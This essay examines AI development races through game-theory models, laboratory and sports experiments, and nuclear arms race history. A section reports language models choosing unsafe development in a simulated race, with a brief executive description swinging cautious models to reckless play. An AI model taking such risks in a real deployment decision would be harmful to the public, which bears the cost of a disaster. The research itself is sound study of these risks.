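Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the player who deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs 10, and there is an 80 percent chance that it will be safe. If it causes a disaster, both players lose 500. The player who deploys first can expect 80 − 100 − 10, or −30, and the other can expect −100, so deploying first is better by 70. If each player would lose 5,000 in a disaster instead, the expected payoffs are −930 and −1,000, and deploying first is still better by 70.

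A player in this position deploys as soon as AGI is worth more than 12.5, which is the cost of 10 divided by the 80 percent chance of success. A player with no rival would wait until it was worth 137.5, enough to make up for the expected loss from disaster. Tan calls the range between the two the "suicide region", because players who deploy there expect to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. Tan also shows that the region grows with the size of the disaster. If the loss is 5,000, it extends to 1,262.5. The players still deploy at 12.5, so a larger loss doesn't make them race more, but more of their deployments fall in the suicide region.

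Tan's algebra is correct, and it resembles the reason firms race at an expected loss in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' crowded market. But the conclusion depends on premises that may not hold.

The most important assumption is that waiting doesn't lower the risk, because the size of the disaster cancels out only if that is true. Tan assumes that the chance of safe deployment rises with the time spent on safety research, yet compares leading and following as if both happened at the same moment. If one player holds back and the other isn't quite ready, there is more time for research. Suppose this delay is a year, and that a year of research raises the chance of safe deployment from 80 to 84 percent. The player who waits then faces a 16 percent risk instead of 20 percent, so the advantage of leading is 70 minus 4 percent of the loss. Leading is still better by 50 if the loss is 500, but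 waiting is better by 130 if the loss is 5,000.

Tan accepts part of this, agreeing that a leader who knows its rival is years behind can take its time, even in the suicide region. The cancellation therefore applies to the end of a close race, when both players are ready to deploy and holding back would gain almost no time.

The model also assumes that someone will deploy. Players choose between going first and going second, and the model leaves out the possibility that both hold back, which would give each of them 0. Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much this assumption matters. In the nuclear version, a side that waits survives. With the same numbers, it won't attack unless the prize is worth at least 137.5, which is exactly the threshold for a player with no rival. The disaster deters in the nuclear version but not in the race, because in the race the rival deploys if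 a player waits.

If players can hold back together, the suicide region becomes a coordination game. With a prize of 100 and a loss of 500, for example, each player gets 0 if both hold back, −30 by deploying alone, −100 by holding back while the other deploys, and about −65 if both try to deploy first, so each does best by matching the other. At every prize where players might race to ruin, they could therefore also agree to stop. A larger disaster widens this range of prizes.

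### When the loss is large enough to change the game

In a model by Abraham and colleagues at the research organization RAND, two countries each choose a baseline strategy or an accelerated one, so mutual restraint is an option from the start. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss of *c*.

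Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and a loss of *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds the loss, and a coordination game if the loss exceeds the gain. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25 percent, which makes the gain 20. The table shows one country's payoffs with a small loss and a large one.

| Shared loss (*c*) | Both hold back | It accelerates, rival holds back | It holds back, rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
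|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 50 | 60 | 30 | −10 | 10 |

If the rival holds back, whether a country gains by accelerating depends on the size of the loss. Accelerating raises its payoff from 60 to 70 when the loss is 10, but lowers it to 30 when the loss is 50. If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 20 in both rows of the table. This is Tan's cancellation, and it means that mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the loss is.

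If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, it does better to hold back too when *q* is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*. With a loss of 50, it needs to be at least 40 percent sure that its rival will hold back, but with a loss of 200, 10 percent is enough. For the players in Tan's example, a similar calculation gives a threshold of 54 percent for a loss of 500 and about 4 percent for a loss of 5,000.

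A worse catastrophe thus deters racers by reducing how much they need to trust a rival before they hold back. It can't deter anyone who is certain that the rival will go ahead. Tan defends that certainty by arguing that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, the rival's acceleration is a given. But Fudenberg and Koh's firms are also in the middle of a race, and they stop because each can see the other stop and knows that the other will want to. Tan's conclusion needs a further condition, such as very slow detection, very little trust, or a final move too quick to respond to.

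A single deployment that decides the race might be such a move. AI development so far has consisted of many releases, which has given rivals time to respond to one another. It is unclear whether the last steps to AGI would be different.

Abraham and colleagues' model also makes the convenient assumptions that the baseline strategy adds no catastrophic risk and that, as in the earlier weapon-building example, a second side adds no danger by pressing on. They acknowledge that changing the second assumption could change the countries' strategies. In the example, if the second country's acceleration added more than 20 to the loss, a country would do better to hold back even against a rival that was racing ahead.

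They also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and careful development may earn more in the meantime. With a loss of 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 10 when AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI is 10 percent in each round, careful development has to earn only about 1.1 more per round to remove the incentive to accelerate. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 10 more, so restraint becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer. With a loss of 50, restraint becomes easier to maintain as AGI gets closer, because accelerating alone brings a net loss and a higher chance of AGI makes that loss more immediate.

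Others have reached similar conclusions about the size of the loss. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states for superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

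*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how likely a disaster must be to create a coordination game. A 10 percent chance is enough if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

A commenter questioned whether leaders would see disaster as much worse than victory. Someone who expects AI to save them from aging and death might value winning about as much as they fear disaster, and would then stop only if the chance of disaster reached 50 percent. The stopping point depends on how the decision-makers themselves weigh the two outcomes, which nobody has measured.

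### Would a warning disaster slow the race?

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not shock rivals into cooperating, although many people expect a "Chernobyl for AI" to do so. The disaster might convince rivals that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but the size of the catastrophe does not affect when they deploy.

A warning could also change players' estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and that probability does not cancel out in Tan's model. If the chance of safe deployment fell from 80 to 40 percent, the prize would have to be worth 25 instead of 12.5 before anyone deployed, which would make no difference to players competing for a prize of 100. In Fudenberg and Koh's first example, by contrast, the ceiling would fall from 3.47 to 1.73 if firms learned at the start that the hazard was twice as high.

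A warning may even speed up the race if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a player believes its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70 percent chance. The player then has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This premium equals the difference between the two probabilities times the loss from a disaster. It is 50 for a loss of 500 and 500 for a loss of 5,000, so the players who fear disaster most would hurry most. Two rivals can't each be safer than the other, so at least one would be hurrying because of a mistaken belief.

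Tan points out that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025, while experts were warning of existential risk. This fits the cancellation argument, but it fits other explanations equally well. Leaders may not have believed the warnings, or they may have thought the advantage of being first outweighed the expected loss, in which case the race would be an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

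Even Tan allows that a severe enough warning could work if it led governments to change the players' incentives, for instance by making developers liable for unsafe deployment. Abraham and colleagues mention that small accidents caused by acceleration might provoke a public backlash and stall development, in which case racing would put a country at risk of falling behind. A public disaster could also show each side that the other is frightened too. Each would then have more reason to expect the other to hold back, and in a coordination game that may be enough to make it hold back as well.

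## Do people and AI models escalate in experiments?

In the formal models, racers know the odds and work out their best response. Real people may do neither, so researchers have tested whether they still respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an AI race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company racing the other to develop a technology.

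In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A Safe move took a player 1 step forward and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more right away. Against a Safe rival, an Unsafe move earned 2.4 units and a Safe move earned 1. Against an Unsafe rival, they earned 2 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

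The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the share of their moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. In the 60 percent version, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser always kept their smaller earnings.

The table shows what players could expect in a race of average length (nine rounds) if they never changed their choice. The last column shows what participants did from the second round on.

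| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe | Participants' moves that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 56% |

In the 10 percent version, Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. In the 60 and 90 percent versions, the choice between always Safe and always Unsafe is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other. But players could also mix their moves, and they gained a lot by being slightly bolder than a Safe rival. Even in the 90 percent version, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds wins the race by half a step at a 10 percent risk of a setback, which raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 99.

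Fernández Domingos and Han recorded two main predictions before collecting their data, and both failed. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the rates were almost identical. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among gambles, to predict how they played, but found no significant relationship.

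The researchers added the 10 percent version later. People played Unsafe more often in it, but the difference is hard to interpret. About 69 percent of the participants in that version came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two. The difference was also no longer statistically significant after adjusting for participants' backgrounds and accounting for paired players' influence on each other.

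### Answering a rival's move

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals' moves. If a player had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by a factor of about 1.8. That would raise a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe to 65 percent.

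Exploratory findings like this one are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because searching data for patterns turns up some that are due to chance. A researcher who tests 20 relationships that don't exist has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that passes the usual 5 percent significance test. The response to rivals is unlikely to be such a fluke, since it passes a much stricter test and appears in several versions of the analysis.

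Its size is less certain. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to use a type of analysis that allows for some pairs being bolder than others throughout. In that type of analysis, the factor is only about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 percent level. Some of the larger figure may therefore come from pairs in which both players were bold anyway. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having a computer play the rival and choose its moves at random.

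In this experiment, too, only the player who made an Unsafe move could suffer a setback from it. The move threatened a rival's chance of winning, but bystanders had nothing to lose. The results suggest that people will match a rival's risks when each side bears its own, but the experiment didn't test whether they would do the same if one side's accident could ruin both.

### Falling behind

Despite the paper's title, its evidence on falling behind is weaker than its evidence on matching. When both players had just played Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. This result is barely significant at the 5 percent level, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. Among players who had just played Unsafe, those further behind were estimated to be less likely to play Unsafe again. When the analysis assumes that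 race position has the same effect in all these situations, players who are behind are no more likely to play Unsafe.

Professional sport, where the rewards are much larger, provides better evidence. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Heavier lifts score higher but are more likely to fail. Lifters have to announce the weight they will attempt, so the risk they take is visible even when the lift fails.

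Lifters took the least risk when they were in first place. The weight they attempted rose as their rank fell to sixth, then decreased, and from about seventeenth place it was no different from a leader's. A lifter in sixth place attempted at least 1.8 kilograms more than the same lifter would have in first, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The difference is 0.7 to 0.9 kilograms with simpler statistical methods, but the rise and fall remain. Among neighboring ranks, the attempted weight differed most between first and second place and between third and fourth, where a medal is at stake.

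This pattern resembles Stafford and colleagues' prediction that racers will gamble when they are slightly behind but not when they are hopelessly behind. Genakos and Pagliero also found that a lifter was at least 10 percent more likely to lift a given weight when in sixth place than when in first, probably because leaders feel more pressure, so a leader who chooses a cautious course may still carry it out badly.

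The distance between rivals matters as well as their order. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) studied 130 World Cup races in biathlon, in which athletes ski several laps and stop to shoot at targets between them. Skiing hard just before shooting saves time but makes the athlete's aim less steady. Athletes with one rival less than five seconds ahead skied the stretch before the last shooting round about 0.2 standard deviations faster than those with none. A rival just behind had about a quarter of that effect.

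Some of this could be due to slipstreaming, since skiing behind someone else is easier. Gürtler and colleagues argue against that explanation because the effect was stronger on the fourth lap, when strategy should matter less, than on the third. Either way, the added danger was tiny. Skiing one standard deviation faster led to about 6 percent more missed shots, so one close rival ahead would cause an athlete to miss about one extra shot in more than 100 races.

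### When everyone shares the loss

In a collective-risk game, a disaster hits all the players at once. Six people each receive €40 and can pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps the money they have left. If it falls short, they all lose that money with a probability announced at the start. Players who hold back money therefore increase the risk for the whole group.

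Each player who pays an equal share spends €20 and keeps €20. If nobody pays, each keeps an average of €36 when the risk is 10 percent but only €4 when it is 90 percent. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows that the group does better by reaching the target once the risk is above 50 percent. Even then, a player who expects the others to pay nothing should pay nothing too, so this is another stag hunt.

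*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2017) describes the results of the original experiment. Most groups missed the target, and even at a 90 percent risk only about half reached it. Huynh and colleagues likewise report that human groups succeed mostly when the risk is high. So people are more careful when a shared danger is large, but far less careful than they should be. The groups that failed at 90 percent faced a nearly certain loss that they could have avoided for half of their money.

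In experiments on climate negotiations, players who knew where the dangerous threshold was almost always avoided it, but cooperation collapsed when its location was uncertain. This is discouraging for dangerous technologies, because developers generally don't know how far they can go before a disaster becomes likely.

Giving up direct control may help people cooperate. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), people played the same game at a 90 percent risk, and those who let artificial agents play for them cooperated more than those who made each decision themselves.

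Unlike a race, collective-risk games offer no prize for having the most money, although players who pay less than the others do end up with more. Players are therefore probably less tempted to take risks than companies competing for a market would be.

### Language models in the same games

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play Fernández Domingos and Han's race, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. It ranged from 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models and was 56 percent for people.

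The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. The table shows the share of Unsafe moves made by people and by five of the models.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

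Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the level of risk, playing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while the gap between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano would do.

People varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game fit one of two. A model whose average is close to the human average, such as GPT-5.4-nano, is therefore not a good substitute for human participants.

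Pham and colleagues also ran races with more than two players, using only the two GPT models. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as rivals were added. Changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so these races can't settle the disagreement among the formal models about whether more rivals make things worse.

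In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described the company's executive as a bold risk-taker, it played Unsafe less often in last place (50 percent) than in the lead (63 percent). This is probably because Unsafe moves are faster, so the copies that played Unsafe most often got ahead. It is therefore hard to measure the effect of falling behind in any race where players' own moves determine their positions.

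Changing the executive's description from the most cautious type to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points across the seven models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, two of which were outside the main group. No change in the game's actual risk had an effect that large on any of the five models in the table.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave their main comprehension test to a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. Its rate of Unsafe play ranged from 0 to about 33 percent depending on the story used to present the same game.

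In the shared-loss game, by contrast, Huynh and colleagues found that most models hardly responded to the danger. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of the five paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four paid even when the risk was zero and paying could only cost them money. Several correctly identified which strategy would earn more at a given risk but kept paying the same amounts.

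The prompt had hinted at an equal split and told the models that the group "must" reach its target, but removing the hints or using neutral wording made little difference. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most models paid less at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little when the risk was low and a full share when it was high.

A group of such models looks careful, but it would behave the same way if there were no danger. Huynh and colleagues also mixed two models in one group, and a single player that stopped paying in the last round often caused the whole group to miss the target. Players who pay less always end up with at least as much as the others in their group, so anyone choosing models by their earnings within a group would tend to pick the least cooperative one.

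These experiments don't show how an AI system would act if a company used it to help decide when to release a product. The models had nothing at stake, most were small and inexpensive versions, and the games left out regulators, communication and harm to the public. But the experiments do give a reason not to assume that AI advisers would reduce risk-taking in a race, because different models responded very differently to the same incentives, and a line or two of instructions could make a cautious model reckless.

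### How far the evidence goes

Some direct evidence suggests that competitors match a rival's risk-taking, but it comes mainly from one exploratory analysis of a game with small stakes. Competitors also take more risks when they fall behind but can still catch up, and the evidence for this is stronger from weightlifters than from the laboratory race. The size of the risk affects behavior less consistently. People took no more care when the maximum private risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but groups facing a shared loss did cooperate more when that loss was very likely.

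These experiments tested racing and shared danger separately. A direct test of escalation toward catastrophe would give a prize to whoever is ahead and make any player's disaster wipe out everyone's earnings. Fernández Domingos and Han's game could do this with a small change to its rules.

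## Did the nuclear arms race raise the risk of catastrophe step by step?

The nuclear arms race rewarded the side that was ahead, but a disaster would have struck both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union took many steps that increased the danger. Some were responses to a rival's move, while others came from domestic pressure or from leaders' belief that the rival had done far more than it had.

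### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

When Teller suggested in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the air or the oceans, the Americans thought they were racing Germany. The physicist Arthur Compton, who supervised the research, later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously but points out that wartime secrecy prevented outside review.

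The physicists checked the danger by comparing how fast very hot air gains energy from the fusion of nitrogen nuclei with how fast it loses energy as radiation. The burning can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. In a 1946 Los Alamos National Laboratory report that deliberately used assumptions exaggerating the danger, the losses were still greater at every temperature. At a little over 100 billion degrees, they were less than three times the gains. But nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024) in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*.

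That report came a year after the first bomb test. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that it isn't clear whether the scientists used exactly the same reasoning before the test. Hans Bethe, a leading theorist on the project, had already concluded in 1942 that ignition was extremely unlikely. But nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Scientists at Oak Ridge measured this in the 1950s and found fusion even less likely than the report had assumed. A 1979 study ruled out ignition of the air or the oceans under any circumstances.

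In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis for this number in the 1946 report. Bethe told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made it up. Bethe had also written that Buck misunderstood Compton, but as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected her. The number itself is uncertain, since Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, nine times smaller.

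About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a risk of three in a million means an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting future generations. That loss might seem acceptable in a war that was killing tens of millions. Polborn calls such a precise limit fantasy, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. He suggests that 1 percent might have been more realistic, which would raise the expected loss to 23 million lives, although he doesn't derive that figure either.

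Germany was far from building a bomb. Ord notes that its physicists wrongly rejected graphite for their reactors and apparently never considered the kind of uranium bomb that works. In June 1942 German leaders decided against a full-scale program, mainly because a bomb would take too long and use too many resources. Armaments minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler was also bothered that the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't promise a chain reaction would stay under control.

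The Americans found strong evidence in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, and Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test in July 1945. So fear of a German bomb helps explain why the project began but not why the test went ahead.

### Castle Bravo

The hydrogen bomb was more clearly a response to a rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and five months later President Harry Truman announced that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb.

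On March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands in the Castle Bravo test. The explosion had a force of 15 megatons (equal to 15 million tons of TNT), instead of the 6 megatons that planners had expected, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The designers had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, but it greatly increased the force. Fallout reached several inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died that September.

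Ord sees the mistake as a reason to doubt the earlier ignition calculation. Bomb scientists had more time and knowledge in 1954 than in 1942, and they still got an important calculation badly wrong.

Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in the official history *Castle Bravo*, found that the designers had calculated before the test that the yield could reach 15 megatons, and that planners based safety measures for people on the maximum yield. The ignition calculation also relied on a worst case, so Bravo is weaker evidence against it than the gap between the expected 6 megatons and the actual 15 suggests. But Kunkle and Ristvet concluded that fallout would have contaminated the islands even at the expected yield. The safety plan failed because the planners misjudged where the fallout would go.

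The accident led to calls for a halt to nuclear testing, but the US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within two months. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, they argued that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could break the agreement and catch up during the pause. The leader in a race can therefore have as much reason to reject a pause as the side that is behind.

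### Bombers in the air

By the late 1950s, American commanders feared that Soviet missiles could destroy their bombers on the ground. For much of the 1960s, the US Air Force therefore kept about a dozen B-52s armed with hydrogen bombs in the air at all times. A surprise attack couldn't destroy these planes, but keeping them in the air was a state risk, in the terms used earlier, because every day of flying brought another chance of a crash.

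In January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One of its two bombs went through most of its arming steps as it fell, and a government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In January 1966, another B-52 collided with its refueling plane above Palomares, Spain, killing seven airmen. The conventional explosives in two of the four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the countryside, and the US Navy took almost three months to recover a third bomb from the sea. Two years later, a B-52 caught fire and crashed on the ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four bombs went off.

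In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes how the Thule accident could have been much worse. The base had a radar that watched for Soviet missiles, and the bomber circled above to confirm that the base was still there. If one of the plane's bombs had caused a nuclear explosion, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent at the same time, as they would in a Soviet attack. The bomber, meant as a safeguard against surprise attack, could therefore have caused a convincing false alarm.

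The Soviet Union didn't copy these flights and kept its bombers on the ground, generally without nuclear weapons aboard. The United States had raised the danger for both countries in response to Soviet missiles, but the Soviet Union did not then take a greater risk itself.

The flights ended soon after the Thule crash. By then, the United States had enough missiles in underground silos and submarines to survive a surprise attack, so it could stop the flights without losing the advantage they had provided.

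### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, some American officials expected the Soviets to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, far more than the United States. Khrushchev encouraged the idea by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

The missile gap favored the United States. Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem, later wrote that intelligence in 1961 showed four Soviet long-range missiles against about 40 American ones. The United States still built 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, which was behind, tried to make up some of the difference by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and by about 1970 it had more long-range missiles than the United States.

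Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, came to see the nuclear arms race as a cycle of action and reaction. He said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The United States had built missiles in response to Soviet missiles that didn't exist, and the Soviet Union then responded to the American buildup.

Domestic politics also affected the number of missiles. The Air Force had asked for thousands of Minuteman missiles, and by one widely repeated account, McNamara told Kennedy that about 950 was the smallest number Congress would accept.

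The later record is even harder to explain as simple matching. The US stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and then shrank, while the Soviet stockpile kept growing for almost 20 years. Harold Brown, secretary of defense under President Jimmy Carter, complained that the Soviets kept building whether the Americans built or cut. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed that after the missile gap, American forecasts of Soviet missile deployments had repeatedly been too low. Exaggerated fears therefore can't explain the whole race.

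### Less time to decide

Beyond a certain point, more warheads would make a war worse but not much more likely. Changes in the weapons' speed and accuracy probably affected the likelihood of war more, because they changed how long leaders would have to decide what to do.

| Step | Advantage sought | Risk added | Was it a response to the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US missiles that can launch within minutes, from 1962 | Firing before an attack destroys them | Less time to catch a mistake | Partly, but the United States overestimated the Soviet force |
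| Several warheads on each missile (US from 1970, Soviet Union from the mid-1970s) | Getting past missile defenses and hitting more targets | A stronger temptation to strike first | Yes, on both sides, though the United States overestimated Soviet defenses |
| Plans to launch on warning | Retaliating before silos are hit | A false alarm could start a war | Yes, as missiles became more accurate |
| Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at Europe, from 1976 | Replacing older, less accurate missiles | Faster attacks on Western Europe | Only partly |
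| US Pershing II missiles in West Germany, from 1983 | Matching the SS-20 | Perhaps ten minutes' warning for targets in the western Soviet Union | Yes |

Putting several warheads on each missile meant that a first strike could destroy more missiles than it used. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker would need 2,000 missiles to destroy the other side's, twice as many as it has. If each carries ten, the attacker needs only 200 and has 800 left. Each side then has more reason to fear losing its missiles if it waits. Henry Kissinger, who was national security adviser when the United States began deploying these missiles, later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

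Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. It protects missiles that would otherwise be lost in their silos but leaves leaders only minutes to find out whether the warning is real.

The Soviet Union responded to the fear of a fast attack with Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Perimeter, in service from 1985, may have reduced the pressure to launch on an uncertain warning, since leaders who trusted it had less reason to do so. However, the system itself could have malfunctioned.

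### False alarms

On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) reported a massive Soviet missile attack. US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the president's emergency command plane took off, according to Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* identifies routine testing of an overworked computer system as the apparent cause of the false alarm.

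A memo to President Carter confirms the false warning and describes how test data got into the warning system, which automatically sent the alarm to command centers in three countries. The best-known version of what happened next is less certain. In that version, a military assistant, William Odom, woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a call at three in the morning, and Brzezinski was about to call the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Notes that Odom took at the time, released in 2020, raise doubts about whether Odom's call happened that way. Brzezinski may have combined two different alarms.

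A worn-out computer chip produced another false warning on June 3, 1980, and almost the same thing happened three days later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, records that some bomber crews rushed to their planes and started the engines.

The most serious known Soviet case came on September 26, 1983, at a time of high tension, when a new satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had apparently triggered it. The story became public only in the 1990s and relies heavily on the memories of Petrov and his commander, so its details are less certain than those of the American alarms.

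The arms race helped determine what a computer chip failure could lead to, though it didn't cause the chips to fail. In March 1980, Soviet test missiles briefly seemed to threaten North America, and according to a White House memo, American officers held a five-minute emergency conference. That is a small part of the half hour a missile takes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, but it would be half of a ten-minute warning.

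### How likely was nuclear war?

No one can measure the yearly probability of nuclear war directly, and published estimates differ enormously. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the engineer Martin Hellman multiplied the probabilities of the steps that lead to war. He counted one crisis on the scale of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 50 years, or 2 percent a year. He then assumed a 10 to 50 percent chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10 to 50 percent chance that its use would lead to full-scale war. The result is between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year.

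Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, considered only wars that start by mistake. They combined data on past false alarms with assumptions about how often leaders would believe one. Their 90 percent range for the chance of such a war is roughly 0.02 to 7 percent a year.

A third method is to ask people for estimates. In a 2024 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 1 percent. Spread evenly over the period, these figures come to about 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year.

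The absence of nuclear war since 1949, when the Soviet Union got the bomb, doesn't narrow the range much. By the 95 percent standard used earlier, 77 years without a nuclear war rule out only a constant risk above 3.8 percent a year. Hellman's lowest figure implies a 1.5 percent chance of war over those 77 years, and his highest implies 32 percent.

None of these estimates shows how much of the risk came from the two sides reacting to each other. Measuring that would require estimates for each stage of the race, and even the average risk is uncertain by a factor of 25 or more.

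### Safer weapons and smaller arsenals

Some risks fell during the race. Starting in the early 1960s, the United States fitted many of its weapons with electronic locks, so that no one could set them off without a code. It also described the locks publicly, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt them. Because an unauthorized launch could have destroyed both countries, each gained when the other's weapons were more secure.

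Designers also made warheads less likely to produce a nuclear explosion in an accident. In the accidents at Palomares and Thule, conventional explosives in the bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. Later warheads used explosives that are much harder to set off by fire or impact.

Commanders sometimes resisted safeguards that might slow a launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denies this.

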